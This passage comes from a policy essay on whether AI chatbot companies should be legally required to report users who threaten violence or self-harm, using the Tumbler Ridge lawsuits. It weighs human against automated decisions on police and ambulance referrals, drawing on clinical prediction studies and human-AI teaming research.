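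Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that cases like Tumbler Ridge show the risk of leaving the decision to companies that profit from the product. A legal duty to report would address part of that criticism, since a company could no longer put its reputation first. But it would also encourage companies to report anything doubtful, because they would be penalized for failing to report and not for false alarms. A good law would need to limit both self-interested silence and excessive reporting.

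Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This duty applies to all hosting services, not just the online platforms that must handle complaints about bans. A chatbot that stores users' conversations may count as a hosting service, but this is unsettled.

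Canada is considering its own rules in Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026. The bill would ban social media accounts for children under 16, cover chatbots and create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, according to DLA Piper (2026). The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that chatbot companies would need crisis intervention protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence.

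Companies would also have to be open about their thresholds for reporting a crisis, according to To Do Canada. This would be an improvement, because outsiders could then criticise a threshold before someone dies. But a company could comply and still keep its threshold as high as OpenAI's was in June 2025.

The bill will have little effect soon. A parliamentary committee was due to start hearings in the week of 16 November. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations. The regulator would take about 18 months to set up, so it might not start work until mid-2028 even if Parliament passed the bill in January 2027. Prime Minister Mark Carney said in September that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge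 ChatGPT reports*, found it unclear whether he meant this bill or a new one.

British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). The province has also sued OpenAI over the company's failure to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). It filed the case in California and alleges that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

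American courts may settle some of these questions before any parliament does. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI filed dozens of motions in September to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge cases. In its December motion, OpenAI relies partly on the First Amendment, arguing that ChatGPT's users have a right to receive information and ideas. That argument might protect ChatGPT's answers, but it does little to explain why the company did not call the police.

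OpenAI has addressed that question more directly in a Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, whose accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. The company argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It is harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where its staff had read the conversations and debated whether to report them.

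If a company becomes liable only when its employees have read a threat, it could have an incentive to protect itself by having them read fewer conversations. A court that finds a duty to warn would therefore do better to base it on what a reasonable company would have noticed, which is close to the standard the California court applied to therapists in 1976.

A federal judge in California is due to hear OpenAI's motion on 11 February 2027, a year and a day after the attack. British Columbia's chief coroner will also hold a public inquest. According to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), it will examine the role of AI, how the attacker got her weapons, whether state systems failed, and what mental health care was available in a remote town.

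## Whether the gravest decisions should stay with people

Human judgment doesn't guarantee a good decision. In June 2025, OpenAI's managers decided not to tell the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar, and the company has since accepted that it should have. Even so, many people think that software should never decide alone to report a user to the police, send an ambulance against someone's wishes or tell a parent about a suicide plan. The five main arguments for this view each have at least one weak point.

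### Facts outside the chat

A person should make the gravest decisions, because the right decision often depends on facts that the chat does not contain, such as whether someone is afraid of her father. People can find out these facts, but software can't.

A reviewer who only reads the log has no better access to the facts than the software does. People gain an advantage when they can ask questions or see the user. A helpline operator, for example, judges the risk during the call instead of piecing it together afterwards (*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, 2026). In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 read transcripts of three simulated psychiatric interviews, while 108 clinicians watched videos of them. For symptoms that have to be observed, such as restlessness,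 GPT-5.1 answered "not assessable" 63 percent of the time, compared with 3.9 percent for individual clinicians.

Nock, Millner and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of Suicide Attempts*, cite research showing that patients often disclose more sensitive information to a computer than to a clinician. The argument therefore supports leaving the decision to someone who can talk to the user or the family, such as a crisis counsellor. It would no longer be persuasive if software could phone Ruth's mother and ask the right questions.

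### Someone to answer for the decision

Someone must explain a decision that can deprive a person of liberty or life, and accept the blame if it was reckless. Software can't accept blame, so it seems that a person has to make the decision.

But people can answer for decisions they did not make case by case. A factory owner answers for an unguarded machine without operating it. Similarly, an executive who lets software call the police when a conversation scores above a certain threshold can answer for that choice. It makes less sense to hold a reviewer with six minutes per case responsible, because the reviewer did not choose the detector, the threshold or the number of staff.

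Having a person decide doesn't settle who is responsible either. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, the plaintiffs and OpenAI still disagree about who decided not to make a report. A company that takes this argument seriously should record who made each grave decision and why, and name the executive who approved the policy behind it.

### One mistake, repeated

A company may use the same model for every user, so if the model misreads a phrase in one conversation, it will probably misread it in thousands of others. Different people make different mistakes, so having people decide should limit the damage from any single error.

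Suppose 10,000 users a week start using a slang phrase that sounds like a threat. A model with a 10 percent chance of misreading the phrase will wrongly flag either all 10,000 users or none. If 100 reviewers share the cases and each has a 10 percent chance of misreading the phrase, they will wrongly flag about 1,000 users. The number of mistakes is the same on average, but the model's mistakes happen all at once. If each flag led to a police visit, one faulty update could overwhelm the police and send them to a single group of users.

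A large, sudden error is also easier to notice, and one update can correct it, while scattered human mistakes may continue for years. People also make the same mistakes as one another. Lenz and colleagues compared clinicians' most common answers for 300 ratings (100 symptoms in each of three interviews) with those of an expert panel, and found that 69 were wrong.

The company can get much of the same protection by limiting how many serious actions software may take in an hour. If the number suddenly rises, the software should stop and alert a person, who can cancel the remaining actions.

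### The right to a hearing

Anyone who faces a serious penalty should be able to give their side to someone who can change the outcome. Only a person can properly weigh an explanation that nobody anticipated, so a person should decide.

European law partly reflects this argument. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) found that many laws of this kind let people ask for human review after the decision. He objects that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask, and that the review comes after the harm has happened.

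The claim that only a person can weigh an unexpected explanation is weaker than it was in 2021, when Green was writing about algorithms that follow fixed rules and cannot adapt to unusual circumstances. A current chatbot can ask a novelist why she wants to know about guns and make sense of her answer. But she may still feel that nobody has heard her, and Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm.

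A hearing is also more practical for some decisions than for others. A banned user can explain themselves to a reviewer and get the account back. Asking a suicidal user about their plans gives them a hearing before anyone intervenes. But if a company asks a possible attacker to comment before it reports them to the police, it may give them time to attack.

### Human contact

Contact with other people may protect someone in crisis, which is one argument for having a person make the decision. But a reviewer can read Ruth's conversation and dismiss the flag without ever speaking to her. She needs someone to talk to, whether a person or an automated system decides to bring them in.

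Experts and helpline users value contact with a person. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside argues in Psychiatric Times' *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025) that chatbots should connect users with people and pass acute crises directly to a helpline. *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025) describes an Australian survey in which about half the respondents said they would be less likely to use a crisis service if they knew it relied on automation. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21.5 percent of clients who suspected they were talking to an AI on an Indian crisis line explicitly said they preferred a human.

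These findings are about preferences rather than deaths or suicide attempts. People who contact a human helpline are also more likely than people who open a chatbot to want a human.

### How well clinicians predict suicide

The argument for letting software decide starts with the weaknesses of human judgment. In *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), Joseph Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies from the previous 50 years and found that predictions of suicidal thoughts and behaviour were only slightly better than chance and had not improved over that time.

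The studies tested risk factors, usually one at a time, rather than clinicians' overall judgment, so they do not show that clinicians predict badly. *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm*, by Woodford, Spittal and colleagues, provides more direct evidence. It pooled eight evaluations with 22,499 predictions about hospital patients. Clinicians had rated as high risk only 31 percent of the patients who later harmed themselves or attempted suicide. Among patients rated high risk, 22 percent did so, compared with about 14 percent of all patients.

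Software may predict suicide better than clinicians do, but the evidence is mixed. Corke, Mullin and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, compared the odds of suicide in high-risk and lower-risk groups. The high-risk group's odds were 11.6 times as high when machine learning had picked the group and 4.7 times as high when clinicians had, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across all the methods, only 2.8 percent of people rated as high risk died by suicide.

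Nock and colleagues compared how well clinicians and software predicted suicide attempts among the same 1,818 patients, who had come to an American emergency department with psychiatric problems. The researchers measured how often each method gave a higher risk score to a patient who later attempted suicide than to one who did not. Random guessing would do this 50 percent of the time.

| Source of the prediction | Within one month | Within six months |
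|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 67% | 60% |
| Health records | 71% | 65% |
| Patient's questionnaire | 76% | 77% |
| Questionnaire and records | 77% | 79% |
| All three | 78% | 78% |

Adding the clinician's opinion to the other two sources made almost no difference. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the clinicians. The researchers asked them how likely an attempt was if the patient went untreated, so a correct warning would have looked like a mistake whenever treatment worked.

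These studies also address a different problem from the one a chatbot company faces. They are about predicting what patients will do over the following months, while Ruth's reviewer has to decide how to respond to a plan for tomorrow night. Woodford and colleagues recommend allocating care by what patients need instead of by predicted risk. By that standard, Ruth's plan and the tablets in her house are reason enough to help her, even if nobody knows whether she would carry it out. But a company can't avoid prediction when it decides whether to report a user who may be a threat to others.

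### Current models against clinicians

Recent studies suggest that language models assess risk from text about as well as an individual clinician. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of high-risk mental health conversations, a model matched the clinicians' consensus on how severe the risk was 82.5 percent of the time, while pairs of clinicians agreed with each other 75.3 percent of the time. As in the VERA-MH study, the model's comparison was easier because it was compared with a consensus rather than with another clinician.

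Lenz and colleagues scored GPT-5.1 and the clinicians against the same expert panel. GPT-5.1 was right 72 percent of the time and the average clinician 68 percent, even though the clinicians had video. Most of the clinicians were early in their careers. The clinicians' most common answer on each case was right 77 percent of the time, so as a group they did better than the model. A company could not ask dozens of clinicians to read every case, but it could ask three to read the gravest ones. The study covered psychiatric symptoms in general rather than suicide risk.

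Models and people may strike a different balance between misses and false alarms. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier comparison of GPT-4 and clinicians at predicting suicide plans. GPT-4 had a recall of 62 percent against the clinicians' 53, but a precision of 60 percent against their 70. That balance is better suited to a detector that passes cases to someone else than to one that calls the police.

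Agreement also depends on how precise the judgment must be. In *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, five older OpenAI models jointly rated invented journal entries. They matched clinicians 92 percent of the time on whether to intervene, but only 65.6 percent on the exact level of risk.

Newer models have replaced those in these comparisons and may well be more accurate. But none of the studies tested whether software makes better decisions about calling the police or an ambulance. Results in one language also may not carry over to another. On Arabic helpline calls, performance varied substantially between models and with the definition of risk.

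### When no person is available, or wanted

A human decision requires someone to be on duty. Neville describes many helplines as underfunded, understaffed and overwhelmed, so a company can't assume that a counsellor is free at midnight. If nothing can happen without a person, a user may get no help at all.

Some users also choose a chatbot because it is not a person. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she kept from her therapist. According to Whiteside, suicidal people share scripts online that tell a chatbot not to refer them to professionals. These users might stop confiding in the chatbot if a stranger read every disclosure. This is a good reason to limit which disclosures a person reads, but it doesn't show that software should make the grave decisions about the rest.

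A policy of leaving crises to people can also worsen the chatbot's replies. Judd (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, tested an open model, OLMo-2-32b, with the help of 43 therapists and trainees. The more signs of suicide risk a user gave, the less likely the model was to invite further conversation. Judd warns that this may make a user feel abandoned.

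### When a human check protects the company

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight, mostly about governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input. He argues that the evidence doesn't support any of these approaches, because people tend to defer to software and often make things worse when they overrule it. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County were one exception, as they overrode many of their software's errors.

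Green also argues that a human check can shift blame from the people responsible for a faulty system to the people who use it. Detroit police arrested a Black man on the basis of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. The three technology companies that produced the system all blamed the officers who used it. So did the police chief, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen to use such an unreliable system.

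A chatbot company could do the same by having one employee approve hundreds of police reports a day. It could tell the public that a person makes every decision, then blame that employee when the police hurt someone. The danger is smaller for OpenAI's few police referrals than for account bans, which number in the millions.

Green thinks a government agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that is too unreliable to use without frequent corrections. He does not conclude that software should decide alone. He wants agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before they use it, and to show with evidence that any human oversight works. An AI company could meet a similar standard by planting errors in its review queue and publishing how many its reviewers catch.

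### Whether people and software do better together

The obvious compromise is to let software advise and a person decide. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the software gave input and a person made the final decision. The table shows the differences, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

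| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, when people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when software was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something, such as a text | +0.19, not statistically significant |

Combinations of people and software did better than people alone but worse, on average, than whichever of the two was stronger. In one of the experiments, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55 percent of the time, the software 73 percent and the combination 69 percent. With photographs of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the software 73 percent and the combination 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the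 software.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, combinations did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though these comparisons can't prove that dividing the work was the cause.

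The results of Lenz and colleagues suggest the same. When two clinicians disagreed about a symptom, using GPT-5.1's rating was more accurate than picking one of theirs at random. As the tiebreaker, GPT-5.1 did better than a board-certified clinician in the depression and mania interviews but worse in the schizophrenia interview. The researchers calculated these results from existing ratings rather than by testing people working with the model.

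Pham and colleagues studied the Indian crisis line, where counsellors could ask an AI for a draft message and then edit, send or discard it. Of 56 counsellors surveyed, 98.2 percent found the tool helpful. But counsellors substantially changed only 29.5 percent of 94,209 messages. They discarded the rest or sent them almost unchanged, and the study does not separate the two. Counsellors also disagreed about whether the tool was most or least useful in suicide and self-harm cases. Pham and colleagues did not measure whether clients were safer.

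A reviewer who is less accurate than software can still improve decisions by preventing one especially harmful kind of mistake. Suppose software recognises 90 percent of dangerous cases and 95 percent of harmless ones, while a reviewer recognises 80 and 90 percent. The reviewer can stop a police visit but can't order one. The next table assumes their mistakes are independent and, as in the earlier police example, counts a wrongful visit as a loss of 50, a missed case as 100 and a review as 1.

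| Per 1,000 cases | Wrongful visits | Missed dangerous cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% dangerous, software alone | 48 | 5 | about 2,900 |
| 5% dangerous, reviewer can stop visits | 5 | 14 | about 1,700 |
| 50% dangerous, software alone | 25 | 50 | about 6,300 |
| 50% dangerous, reviewer can stop visits | 3 | 140 | about 14,600 |

The reviewer is worse than the software at recognising both kinds of case. With these figures, the reviewer still reduces the total harm, but only if fewer than about one case in ten is dangerous. When half of them are dangerous, the reviewer stops too many necessary visits.

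### Four meanings of "a person decides"

Companies and lawmakers use the phrase "a person decides" for at least four arrangements:

- **Approval:** nothing happens until a person agrees.
- **Veto:** the software acts after a short delay unless a person stops it.
- **Later review:** the software acts immediately, and a person checks the decision afterwards.
- **Policy:** people decide which actions the software may take and at what threshold, but not what happens in each case.

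Requiring a person's approval differs most from giving that person a veto when no reviewer is available. If the only reviewer is asleep, a system that needs approval won't send an ambulance to a man who has taken an overdose, while a system that acts unless vetoed may send one to a novelist who is only writing about an overdose. A veto therefore suits a reported overdose, where delay can be fatal and an unnecessary ambulance does limited harm, while approval suits a police report about a vague threat.

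The next table shows which arrangement each argument supports. The entries are judgments.

| Argument | What it supports | If software becomes more accurate than people |
|---|---|---|
| Facts outside the chat | Approval by someone who can ask questions | Fails once software can gather the same facts |
| Answering for the decision | Policy set by a named person | Still holds |
| Repeated mistakes | A veto, with later review of samples | Partly holds, because a rare error can still affect many users |
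| A hearing | Later review, or approval if there is time to hear the user | Mostly holds |
| Human contact | A counsellor in the conversation, under any of the four | Holds if users benefit from knowing that a person is there |

The case for human approval would therefore be much weaker if software became clearly more accurate, but the case for human control over policy would be just as strong. However accurate the software, people would still have to decide how many wrongful police visits are acceptable to prevent one death.

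Some people would still want a person to approve each police report, because they think it is wrong for a machine to report someone to the police even when the machine is right. This position is coherent, but if software made 20 mistakes in 1,000 grave cases and people made 40, those who hold it would have to accept 20 more wrongful police visits or missed emergencies.

A company can test whether software has reached this point by having it record a decision in each case before a reviewer makes theirs. The company should not act on the software's decision or show it to the reviewer. It can later compare both decisions with what the ambulance crew, the family or the police found, separately for each type of case. The records will have gaps, because the company will seldom learn what happened to people when nobody acted.

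Reported overdoses are the best place to start, since an ambulance crew can often tell within the hour whether the danger was real. If the software proves more accurate than people there, the company could let it act unless a person vetoes the decision, rather than requiring a person's approval first. Decisions about reporting possible attacks to the police should change last, because attacks are so rare that it could take many years to show that the software decides better.
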